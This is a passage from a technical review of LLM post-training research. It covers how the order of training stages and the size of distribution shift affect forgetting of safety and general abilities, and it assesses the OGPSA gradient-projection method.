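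The gradient measurement used the model at the start of the second stage as its reference. Every pair therefore began with h = 0, and its gradient had the full starting weight of 0.5, as if training on the old objective were starting again. Against the original reference, a pair with the average PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness margin of 14.1 would have had a weight of less than one in a million. Resetting the reference keeps the old gradient from vanishing, which weakens the possible objection that a gradient provides little information once its objective has converged. However, it also means that the cosine does not describe the slope of the loss that the first stage reduced.

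A second diagnostic compared the LoRA weights before and after the second stage. That stage changed the weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of their norm, in a direction almost exactly at right angles to the first-stage weights. Bhandari and colleagues take this as supporting evidence that later training does not simply reverse earlier training, but they warn that different LoRA weights can represent the same model.

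A more basic problem is that the direction measured for the first stage is almost entirely the random starting point. LoRA adds pairs of matrices, and the standard software fills one matrix in each pair with random numbers and the other with zeros. With this study's settings, the random numbers in each pair have a squared length of about 32/3. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 such pairs, seven in each of its 32 layers, so the total length before any training is √(224 × 32/3), or about 48.9. The lengths after the first stage were 48.8 to 49.4. Any later update would be nearly at right angles to the random starting point, so a useful version of the test would subtract the starting values first.

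The small cosines do not show that the objectives conflict either, though even accurate cosines would not rule out damage through curvature. The fall in HH-RLHF helpfulness from both starting points is more informative evidence.

### Safety tasks and ordinary tasks in both orders

Ung and colleagues also used the same loss in both stages, but theirs was SFT. They trained Llama-2-7B on a safety task and then a capability task, such as common-sense or science questions, and compared this with the opposite order. Models usually lost more safety performance when the capability task came second than capability performance when the safety task came second. Within the safety tasks, performance fell further for some social groups than for others. A model could therefore keep an acceptable overall safety score while becoming much worse at handling content about one group.

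The rule has exceptions. When a model was trained on a common-sense question set and then on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, its common-sense score dropped by 16.87 points. The study also compares points lost on different tests, which is not quite the same as comparing orders, because a model can lose more points on a task if it had gained more on that task earlier.

Safety does not always lose more than other objectives in other experiments, either. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness lost a larger share of its margin than harmlessness did, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness lost nothing. Ung and colleagues counted tasks such as recognizing toxic statements as safety, whereas Bhandari and colleagues measured a preference between two written answers. Neither result directly predicts how often an assistant will refuse a dangerous request after a later stage. Together, they suggest that the fragility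 of safety training varies, and that a developer needs to test it against the particular data that will follow.

### Why stages do not commute

Two operations commute if swapping them leaves the result unchanged. Training steps generally do not, even when the data stay fixed, because the second step starts from wherever the first one ended and the slope there is slightly different. For one small gradient step on loss A and one on loss B, with learning rate η, the difference is

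θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here θ_AB is the result of stepping on A and then B, θ_BA is the result of the reverse order, and the gradients g and curvatures H are those at the starting point. For example, if A is (θ − 1)², B is (θ + 1)², the starting point is θ = 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, then stepping on A and then B ends at −0.04, and the reverse order ends at +0.04. Each order ends slightly closer to the minimum of the later loss. The order can still matter when the gradients are at right angles, because the formula multiplies each gradient by the curvature of the other loss.

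Order has a much larger effect when a training method uses on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained. Reinforcement learning does this, as does on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model scores each token of those answers. An earlier stage changes the model's answers, and therefore the data for the next stage. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that such stages do not commute.

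The experiments used mathematics and science questions, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student and a 14-billion-parameter one as the teacher. Reinforcement learning first raised the student's score to 38.5%, close to the teacher's 42.1%. Distillation from that teacher then lowered it to 28.4%, about the same as the 29.2% that a student reached through distillation alone, so all the benefit of reinforcement learning was lost. Meanwhile, the student's output probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's, which means the distillation was succeeding at its own objective.

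With distillation first and reinforcement learning second, the same student finished between 38.5% and 43.1%, depending on when distillation stopped. Each method used a different dataset in the two orders, and the number of steps also differed, but a gap of at least ten points is hard to attribute to those differences alone.

Fu and colleagues swapped the order of SFT and reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The original model averaged 34.0 on their reasoning tests. SFT followed by reinforcement learning raised this to 52.5, but the reverse order reached only 37.4. They describe SFT as shifting the model's output probabilities broadly, while reinforcement learning changes them more selectively. If so, a broad change could easily undo an earlier selective one. Niu and colleagues, using a much smaller model, found a similar drop in reward when SFT came second.

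A good score at the end of one stage does not guarantee a good start for the next. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with many variants of the SFT loss, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the variant that scored best after SFT scored worst after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the SFT examples, which came from another model and included steps that the trained model would rarely take itself. When they gave less weight to tokens whose continuations had low probability under the trained model, the final success rate for Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 13.1% with ordinary SFT to as much as 38.3%.

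These results come from reasoning tasks with answers that a program can check, and they are weak evidence of how much order would matter in safety training. Ordinary SFT and DPO use fixed datasets, so an earlier stage cannot change the examples in a later one, but it can when developers sample preference pairs from the current model. The collapse in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed is an example. Earlier safety training had taught the models to refuse most harmful requests, so sampling from them produced pairs of refusals, and training on those pairs led to the collapse.

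Reasoning training also creates an ordering problem for safety. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how models usually receive some safety training first, which later reasoning training can weaken. Repeating safety training at the end can then reduce reasoning ability. Common fixes train the model on safe answers and reasoning from a larger model. *ThinkSafe* instead steers the model toward refusal, has it write its own safety examples, and trains it on those, which keeps the new data closer to what the model already produces. It reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models.

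## Whether the size of the distribution shift predicts forgetting

*ThinkSafe* keeps its safety data close to what the model already writes, on the theory that a smaller shift does less damage. Comparing ordinary pipelines cannot test that theory, because the loss and the amount of training usually change along with the data. Several research groups have varied the shift itself, mostly with mathematics, science and instruction-following data, measuring it by the KL divergence between the model before and after training.

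### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far a trained model π has moved from the original model π₀:

Forward KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Reverse KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sums run over all possible answers y to a prompt. Forward KL is large when the trained model has almost stopped giving answers that the original gave often, and reverse KL is large when it often gives answers that the original rarely gave.

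Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a short refusal 60% of the time, a long refusal 10% of the time, and compliance the other 30%. Two kinds of training both raise its refusal rate to 99%:

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 60% | 84.9% | 1% |
| Long refusal | 10% | 14.1% | 98% |
| Compliance | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Forward KL from the original | 0 | 0.78 | 3.25 |
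| Reverse KL from the original | 0 | 0.31 | 2.16 |

Both models are equally safe on this prompt, but B has moved much further. SFT on long refusals written by another model would produce something like B.

Training on the model's own answers leads towards A. If a developer samples answers from the original model and keeps only the refusals, about six in seven will be short. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that this filtered distribution has the lowest reverse KL of any distribution that always refuses. For any distribution q made up only of refusals,

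KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ filtered π₀) − log P₀(refusal)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is the filtered distribution. In the example, the minimum is −log 0.7, or 0.36.

Reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a refusal and zero for compliance in effect repeats this filtering with fresh samples at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to the perfect-scoring model with the lowest reverse KL from the starting point. They acknowledge that one of these conditions does not generally hold for neural networks, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee anything about a real model.

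The formula also gives a lower bound on the shift that safety training needs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 16% of WildChat prompts before Sun and colleagues trained it. Refusing all of them would require an average reverse KL of at least −log 0.16, or 1.83. If a model never refuses a prompt, its own samples contain no refusals to learn from, so a developer has to get refusals from another source.

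### KL divergence on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and fine-tuned a robot-control model to pick up a can. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed the average score on older tests, including MMLU and IFEval, while SFT lowered it, most sharply after mathematics training.

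The forward KL on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting fairly well, whichever training method was used. Among the language models, a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. This would be useful to developers because they could measure the KL during training without any of the old data.

The relationship was tighter in a toy task, with an R² of 0.96. A small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Forgetting was the accuracy the network lost on pictures of clothing, which it had learned to classify earlier. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL (0.93), but measures of how far the weights moved were much less predictive (0.34 to 0.58). One of these measures counted changes more heavily in weights that mattered for the clothing task, which makes it a rough estimate of the second-order term in the Taylor expansion.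 Its R² was only 0.58, perhaps because many runs moved too far for that approximation to hold.

These correlations do not establish that a larger KL causes forgetting, because the KL is a result of training and a higher learning rate can increase both. The toy task allowed a better test because the researchers could change the labels while still training with SFT. They calculated the always-correct distribution closest to the original network's, which they call the oracle, and drew the SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. In this task, the choice of labels affected forgetting more than the choice of algorithm did.

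This was an easy test for the oracle, though, because its labels were close to a continuation of pre-training, when the network had seen digit pictures with labels drawn at random from the correct ones. Nobody can calculate such an oracle for a language model's essays or refusals, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not try to.

They also say they cannot explain why a shift on the new task should damage old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds forgetting using the KL measured on the old task. By that argument, limiting the KL on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old, but harmful requests look little like IFEval prompts.

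### An offline method with rejected answers

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain why it forgets less. It trains on the model's own answers, and it makes bad answers less likely. DPO on a fixed dataset has only the second feature, so whether it also forgets less depends on which feature protects old abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

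| Method | Whose answers | Pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The model's own | No |
| SimPO | Other models' | Yes |
| SFT | Other models' | No |

1–0 REINFORCE, which trains only on the correct answers among the model's latest samples, retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference method, forgot about as much as SFT. On-policy data therefore seem to matter more for retention than negative examples do.

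SimPO has no reference model, but it is a reasonable stand-in for DPO. The reference changes only the size of a DPO step on a given pair, so both losses push the model's parameters in the same direction on that pair. But they weight the pairs differently, which affects the overall direction of training. The result comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and one task, and the experiment did not include an offline preference method trained on the model's own answers. It suggests that DPO on other models' answers may cause forgetting like SFT does, but provides little evidence about DPO on fresh pairs.

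### When the model's own answers still cause forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but KL predicted forgetting less well in their experiments. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in performance on the tasks a model had not been trained on.

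They ran SFT on either answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or correct answers sampled once from the initial model. For the two smallest models, they also measured the forward KL from the initial model on 100 test examples. Each cell below gives the KL, then the average drop in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT on its own answers | SFT on the 70B model's answers | GRPO |
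|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting across these 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. This is partly because the tasks have such different scales. Llama's GRPO run on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while SFT on IFEval had a KL of 61.1 and 26.2 points of forgetting.

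Comparing runs within a row avoids that problem. GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in all six rows. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two rows. So KL distinguishes reinforcement learning from SFT very well here, but it does not help choose between two SFT datasets.

Surprisingly, Llama lost 34.6 points in one run of SFT on its own correct answers, even though those answers approximate the filtered distribution, which is the closest always-correct distribution to the original. This may be because the model moved far from where it began, as the KL column shows for most rows. The dataset held at most five answers to each prompt, and two epochs of SFT can raise the probability of those particular answers well beyond its original level. Training on data close to the model's original distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that the model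 stays close to it.

When Chen and colleagues drew new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch, SFT on those answers matched the accuracy of training on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting. They tested this on two Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as the new tasks. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except to Llama models trained on IFEval. The protection against forgetting is therefore more likely to come from on-policy data than from the KL penalty.

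Two of the forgetting tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measure safety, but Chen and colleagues report them only as part of the average, so readers cannot tell how much of any drop was a loss of safety. The new tasks were not safety tasks, so at best the experiment bears on whether ordinary training erodes refusals, which is the reverse of the alignment tax.

A lower score may also reflect a change in how the model responds more than a loss of ability. After SFT on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero. The model had probably begun to answer ordinary requests as if they were puzzles, since it is unlikely to have lost every conversational skill.

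On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. In a simple simulation, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the new target was far enough from the model's existing behavior. *CFA* (2026) reports large performance losses in vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning without regularization. A 4-billion-parameter model lost at most about 2 points on any older test after learning a navigation task, but it lost 25 to 39 points on its worst test after learning puzzles or medical questions. The 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions forgot heavily even after learning navigation, so model size alone did not predict forgetting.

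*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports another exception in models taught new facts from documents. Having the model rephrase the documents in its own words before SFT and adding a KL penalty each left roughly the same losses in instruction following, mathematics and coding as ordinary fine-tuning.

How much each skill had improved during the developers' own post-training did predict the losses, with a correlation of about 0.9. Skills that the base model already had were hardly affected. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely during post-training, so refusal may be among the more easily lost skills, though Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test it.

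### Mathematics datasets at different distances

In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the method fixed and varied the data. They ran SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 23 public datasets, each cut to 2.5 million answer tokens. The paper calls these mathematics datasets, but five contain code or general instructions. After each run, the researchers measured the reverse KL from the starting model and the average change in score on five tests of science, general knowledge and coding.

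The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the change in score was −0.85. It is negative because forgetting lowers the score, so moving the model further generally went with more forgetting. The learning rate, number of epochs and token count were the same in every run, so they cannot explain the result.

The datasets differed in other ways, though. Ten contain long chains of reasoning, which the older mathematics sets mostly lack. A model that has learned to reason at length may do worse on a test for reasons unrelated to KL, for instance by reaching the output limit before it answers.

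A second experiment tried to remove such differences by using one set of mathematics problems with three kinds of answer. DeepSeek R1's full reasoning and solution were furthest from the model's own output, R1's solution without the reasoning was closer, and the model's own solutions, checked for correctness, were closest. Both mathematics and coding scores improved as the answers got closer to the model's own. This is the most direct test of shift in a language model among these studies, because the researchers chose the shift in advance. But the answers also differed in length and amount of reasoning, and each version was run only once.

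Gentler training may explain why Koh and colleagues got a good result with the model's own solutions, while Chen and colleagues saw heavy forgetting with self-generated answers. Koh and colleagues used LoRA for one epoch and trained on the answers the model produced by choosing its most likely token at each step. The model already gives these answers a high probability, so SFT on them changes it little.

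They then tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which gives the model an example answer in its prompt and trains its output without the example to be closer to its output with it. The method is on-policy because the model trains on its own samples. Averaged over three small Qwen models and four training sets, the score on 14 older tests fell from 42.8 to 41.3 with SDFT and to 40.5 with ordinary SFT. But the models also learned less with SDFT, scoring 44.1 on the new tasks against 52.2 with SFT.

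Koh and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of small models' rewrites. In their method, a somewhat larger model from the same family rewrites the example answers, and SFT uses only the rewrites that reach the right result. That raised the new-task score to 56.4 and left the old-task score at about 41.8. The data were off-policy, so an answer does not have to come from the model itself to be close enough to its distribution. The gain in retention over ordinary SFT was only a little over one point.

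Judging closeness by eye can be misleading. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by adding the entropy of the model's prediction to the token's log-probability. A token with a probability of 0.2 scores zero if it is one of five equally likely tokens. If one other token has the remaining 0.8, the score is −1.11, because the choice is less typical. The average is zero for the model's own samples and negative for text from a different distribution. By this measure, answers that a model had rewritten in its own style could look familiar to a person and still be far from what the model would normally write. A small number of unusual tokens accounted for most of the difference.

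### Self-distillation in ACLArena

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a strong counterexample in *ACLArena*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, web search, online-shopping tasks and instruction following, in that order, after which its IFEval score was 84.8. They then applied a method they also call self-distilled fine-tuning, and the score fell to 53.6.

Despite the name, the answers came from four expert models rather than the model being trained. Each expert was trained separately from the same base model on one of the four tasks. The researchers kept the successful answers and ran ordinary SFT on them. This is off-policy training, so the result does not show that training a model on its own samples causes heavy forgetting.

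This result is still odd because the new data included answers from the instruction-following expert, which scored 86.2 on IFEval. Replaying good examples of a skill should have helped preserve it. When Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of training from the base model, which scored 46.0, IFEval rose to between 57 and 62. The training brought a strong model and a weak one to similar scores, which suggests that the data mixture largely determined the final score and that training on it overwrote what the strong model had learned.

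The IFEval score of 53.6 and three other scores also appear in the paper for a different model trained by a different method, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error. The large drop is still believable, because two other versions of the self-distilled model scored 53.8 and 54.0 on IFEval.

The other comparisons fit the idea that on-policy training stays closer to the starting point. Wang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, with the four earlier checkpoints as teachers. IFEval stayed at 84.6, while mathematics and search scores recovered much of their earlier losses. The weights moved far less than in self-distilled fine-tuning, which changed them more than any other method. But measures of distance in the weights predicted forgetting poorly in the toy task.

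### Preference pairs from the model and from others

Developers can refresh on-policy pairs for DPO throughout training or, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes, generate a single batch before it begins. The single batch takes less compute, but it goes out of date as the model changes, much like the answers that the SFT models in *Retaining by Doing* sampled only once.

Models usually learn more from on-policy pairs, which they generate themselves, than from another model's pairs. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on its own pairs and on pairs from the smaller aya-3B. Its own pairs beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings, while aya-3B's pairs added at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a smaller gap. On one benchmark, the model scored 68.4 with on-policy pairs and 65.8 with answers from Qwen2.5-72B. The choice of outside model mattered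 more, since answers from Athene-70B gave only 57.2. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data help mainly with questions that have a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference to open-ended writing.

Evidence about forgetting is thinner, and it does not match the SimPO result. In *CroCo*, DPO on the other model's pairs caused no catastrophic forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compared DPO with SFT using the same amount of data, mix of subjects and training settings, and found that DPO preserved more of the model's existing abilities. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), training a model on new documents lowered its average score on general tests by 0.063, and running DPO afterwards lowered it by only another 0.008. However, half of the DPO data were general preference pairs, which probably helped to prevent forgetting.

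The disagreement may come from what each study held equal. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that had learned the new task equally well. *CapTrack* matched the training settings instead, and a method that learns less under the same settings will often forget less too. The *CroCo* model learned little from the other model's pairs and, as one would expect, forgot little. A fair comparison for safety would match the models' refusal rates on harmful prompts before measuring what else changed.

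SFT before DPO could narrow the gap by making the chosen answers more likely. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) tested this by training small models on a larger model's saved attempts at math and coding problems. DPO alone worked for many of the small models but collapsed for those that gave the chosen answers the lowest probability. With SFT first, their method on average matched the standard approach of generating new answers for SFT.

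This supports SFT as a preparation for off-policy DPO, with some reservations. The SFT stage used the easiest problems and DPO used others, so the model was not trained on the chosen DPO answers during SFT. Tiwari and colleagues also selected answers that had high probability under the larger model, which changes the data as well as the starting point. They measured success on the new tasks, so the benefit may not extend to older abilities.

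Sun and colleagues' safety experiment did use the same refusals in both stages, and the benefit of running SFT first depended on the model. In Llama, it roughly halved the drop in IFEval score during DPO, but SFT had already lowered the score, so the final score was almost the same as after DPO alone. In Qwen, it made the drop during DPO larger. Neither model wrote its own refusals, so the experiment did not test the effect of refusals in each model's own words.

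On-policy sampling alone doesn't make safety data harmless either. The collapse in refusals that Razin and colleagues reported came from training on pairs that the models had written themselves. A developer who samples fresh pairs for safety training would still have to check that each pair contrasts a refusal with a response that doesn't refuse.

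## Removing the conflicting part of the safety gradient

A developer can also edit the updates instead of the data. If safety training harms a general ability because part of each safety gradient points in a damaging direction, removing that part should preserve the ability while the model still learns to refuse. Sun and colleagues built Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA) on this idea, so their experiments test both whether this interference causes the harm and whether removing it helps.

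### How OGPSA edits an update

OGPSA needs a small set of ordinary examples to stand in for the abilities worth keeping. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples of helpful answers from UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful answers from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with invented ones. Both sets also supply rejected answers, so the reference loss can take the same form as the safety loss in each stage. Training then runs as follows:

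1. Compute one gradient on a batch of helpfulness examples and another on a batch of truthfulness examples.
2. Turn the two gradients into an orthonormal basis, which is a pair of directions of length one at right angles to each other.
3. Compute the safety gradient on a batch of safety data.
4. Subtract whatever part of the safety gradient lies along the two basis directions, and update the weights with the rest.
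5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, recomputing the basis every 30 steps in SFT or every 5 in DPO.

With 10,000 safety examples and batches of 128, three epochs of SFT take about 234 steps and one epoch of DPO takes about 78, so the basis is recomputed a few times in SFT and about 16 times in DPO. SFT took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, although the OGPSA run processed only about 11% more tokens.

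For a safety gradient g and basis directions u₁ and u₂, the edited gradient is

g̃ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

Take a model with three weights, a helpfulness gradient of (2, 0, 0) and a truthfulness gradient of (1, 1, 0). Scaling the first to length one gives u₁ = (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the part of the second that lies along u₁ leaves (0, 1, 0), which is u₂. If the safety gradient is (−1, 2, 3), the edited gradient is (0, 0, 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order changes in the three losses are:

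| Update | Helpfulness loss | Truthfulness loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety gradient | +0.2 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| OGPSA | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Removing only the harmful overlap | 0 | −0.2 | −1.3 |

The full update would have hurt helpfulness and slightly improved truthfulness. OGPSA blocks both effects because it removes all overlap with the reference gradients, even when the overlap is helpful. The last row follows a rule from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which projects a gradient only when it opposes the protected one. That paper addresses the reverse problem of protecting safety while a user fine-tunes a model for another task. In this example, its rule does better than OGPSA on truthfulness and safety. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes the same drawback in orthogonal projection as a general method, which prevents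 further improvement on old tasks.

Sun and colleagues prove that the edited gradient gives the steepest descent on the safety loss among all directions at right angles to the reference gradients. These permitted directions have no overlap with the part of the gradient that OGPSA removes, so only the remaining part affects how fast the safety loss falls. The loss falls fastest when the step points directly against that remaining part. In the example, the only permitted move is along the third weight.

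This guarantee holds only for the two reference losses and a very small step from the current weights. The reference gradients change once the weights move, and the guarantee doesn't account for curvature. Sun and colleagues caution against reading it as a global guarantee for general ability.

### How much ability comes back

After SFT followed by DPO, projection raises Qwen's average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% and Llama's from 19.74% to 32.98%. The average gain is the mean of ten relative changes from the starting model, so each test's contribution to the improvement can be calculated.

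| Test | Qwen: score without → with projection | Points added to Qwen's average | Llama: score without → with projection | Points added to Llama's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 92.5 → 90.5 | −0.3 | 87.0 → 91.5 | +0.5 |
| WildChat | 65.8 → 63.6 | −1.4 | 59.4 → 45.8 | −8.6 |
| Stereotype | 99.6 → 100.0 | 0.0 | 72.6 → 88.1 | +1.7 |
| StrongReject | 95.5 → 97.1 | +0.4 | 99.9 → 94.5 | −1.0 |
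| SimpleQA | 0.5 → 3.0 | +7.5 | 0.3 → 3.3 | +15.8 |
| GPQA | 31.0 → 31.3 | +0.1 | 26.9 → 28.0 | +0.4 |
| MMLU | 72.1 → 70.6 | −0.2 | 69.0 → 70.0 | +0.1 |
| IFEval | 51.9 → 64.0 | +1.9 | 43.3 → 57.7 | +2.1 |
| HHH | 88.4 → 89.0 | +0.1 | 84.5 → 85.0 | +0.1 |
| AdvGLUE | 66.9 → 72.4 | +0.7 | 34.5 → 43.7 | +2.0 |
| All ten | | +8.8 | | +13.2 |

SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8 points and more than all of Llama's 13.2, because both models started with very low scores on it. Qwen answered about 144 of the test's 4,326 questions correctly before safety training, 23 after SFT and DPO, and 131 with projection. For Llama, the counts were about 82, 12 and 142. Llama therefore answered about 60 more questions correctly with projection than before safety training, which is more than one would expect from a method that only prevents damage.

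Llama's nine tests other than SimpleQA together lower the average by 2.6 points. This figure is also somewhat misleading, because WildChat, which also starts from a very low score, alone lowers the average by 8.6 points. On the remaining eight tests, projection improves scores by an average of 7.6% of the starting score on Llama and 3.3% on Qwen.

The IFEval results are the best evidence for the method. Qwen's score returns to within half a point of the original 64.3, and Llama regains about 60% of its loss. Recovery is uneven on the other benchmarks. Qwen regains about half of its loss on AdvGLUE and very little on GPQA, and its MMLU score falls further.

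Llama's recovery comes with some loss of safety. The drop on WildChat means it declined about 30 fewer of the 219 toxic messages, too many to attribute to chance in sampling the prompts. The tradeoff is clearer after DPO alone, where projection raises IFEval from 41.2 to 63.8 but lowers StrongReject from 97.7 to 85.9. Projection may have just weakened parts of Llama's safety training, in which case a lower learning rate might have given a similar result. A fair test would compare OGPSA with gentler training that reaches the same refusal rates.

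This explanation doesn't work as well for Qwen. Projection hardly changes its safety scores after SFT and DPO, and it improves all four after DPO alone, including StrongReject from 63.6 to 72.6. I-GCG, an automated search for text that breaks a model's refusals, succeeded 24% of the time against the DPO model trained with projection, compared with 54% against the one trained without it. It is not clear why restricting the updates should make a model safer. The guarantee implies only that safety training slows down as little as possible under the restriction.

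### What the protected direction represents

Sun and colleagues varied the reference data to find out which directions matter. These are their results for SFT on Qwen:

| Reference data | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.79 | 57.3 | 90.5 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.16 | 58.0 | 91.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 3.70 | 62.9 | 86.1 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.49 | 63.4 | 88.6 |
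| Both, as two directions | 3.61 | 63.0 | 87.4 |
| Both, as two directions, never refreshed | 1.02 | 58.0 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics only | 3.44 | 60.6 | 91.2 |

The truthfulness examples produce nearly all of the recovery on both tests, while the helpfulness examples alone have almost no effect, even on instruction following. In SFT, a single mixed direction works about as well as the two separate directions that Sun and colleagues argue for, though separate directions gave a somewhat better balance in DPO.

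The mathematics result is more surprising. A reference set of 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, restored performance on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions almost as well as the truthfulness set did. Arithmetic and trivia are unlikely to share much knowledge, but both require the model to give a definite answer. Every target in the safety data is a refusal, so the safety gradient probably includes a push towards refusing whatever the prompt. Any reference set of direct answers would oppose that push, and projection would remove it while leaving the model free to learn which prompts to refuse.

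On this reading, projection mostly prevents over-refusal and does little to protect knowledge, which is also consistent with the small changes on MMLU and GPQA. The helpfulness examples fit this less well, because they also contain ordinary answers. Perhaps their long, varied answers give a less consistent direction than short factual ones. SimpleQA's standard grading separates wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt. Publishing those counts, or the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, would give strong evidence for or against this reading.

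In DPO, projection improved the SimpleQA score only when the basis was refreshed during training. The score was 1.57 without projection, 1.50 with a basis computed once at the start, 2.91 with a refresh every 10 steps and 3.35 with a refresh every 5. The useful direction evidently changes within a short training run, as one would expect of a local method. The fixed basis also serves as a partial control. It involves the same subtraction but brings little benefit, so projection alone cannot explain the recovery.

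The reported tables contain no control with random directions. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) includes a comparable check. It projects onto directions linked to an ability, and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 11.0 to 23.0 on GSM8K with the leading directions, but improved less with the same number of control directions. A random direction would be a weak control for OGPSA, because in a model with 7 billion weights its cosine with the safety gradient is typically about 0.00001, so projection would remove almost nothing. Reference gradients from irrelevant text or from refusals would make a harder test.

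It would also help to know how much of the safety gradient OGPSA removes. If the cosines were as small as those Bhandari and colleagues measured in sequential DPO, where the largest average was 0.028, each direction would account for less than 0.1% of the gradient's squared length. A part that small could still matter if it pointed the same way at every step while the rest varied from batch to batch. Sun and colleagues leave measuring gradient conflict to future work.

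The ablations give a rough idea of the noise. With 50, 100, 150 and 200 reference examples per direction, the IFEval scores after DPO were 61.2, 64.3, 61.9 and 63.4. Differences of two or three points between single runs therefore mean little, but the 12- and 14-point recoveries after SFT and DPO are well outside that range. Some reported scores may also be copying errors. For example, the HHH score for the same SFT run with projection is 89.97 in the main results and 87.07 in the ablations.

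### Protecting a layer's outputs

Older projection methods protect the network's internal activations instead of the gradient of a chosen loss. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) introduced one of the best known, GPM, for networks that learn a series of image-classification tasks. GPM uses the fact that when a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the gradient for one example is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal passed back to the layer. Each update to W therefore lies in the span of the inputs that produced it.

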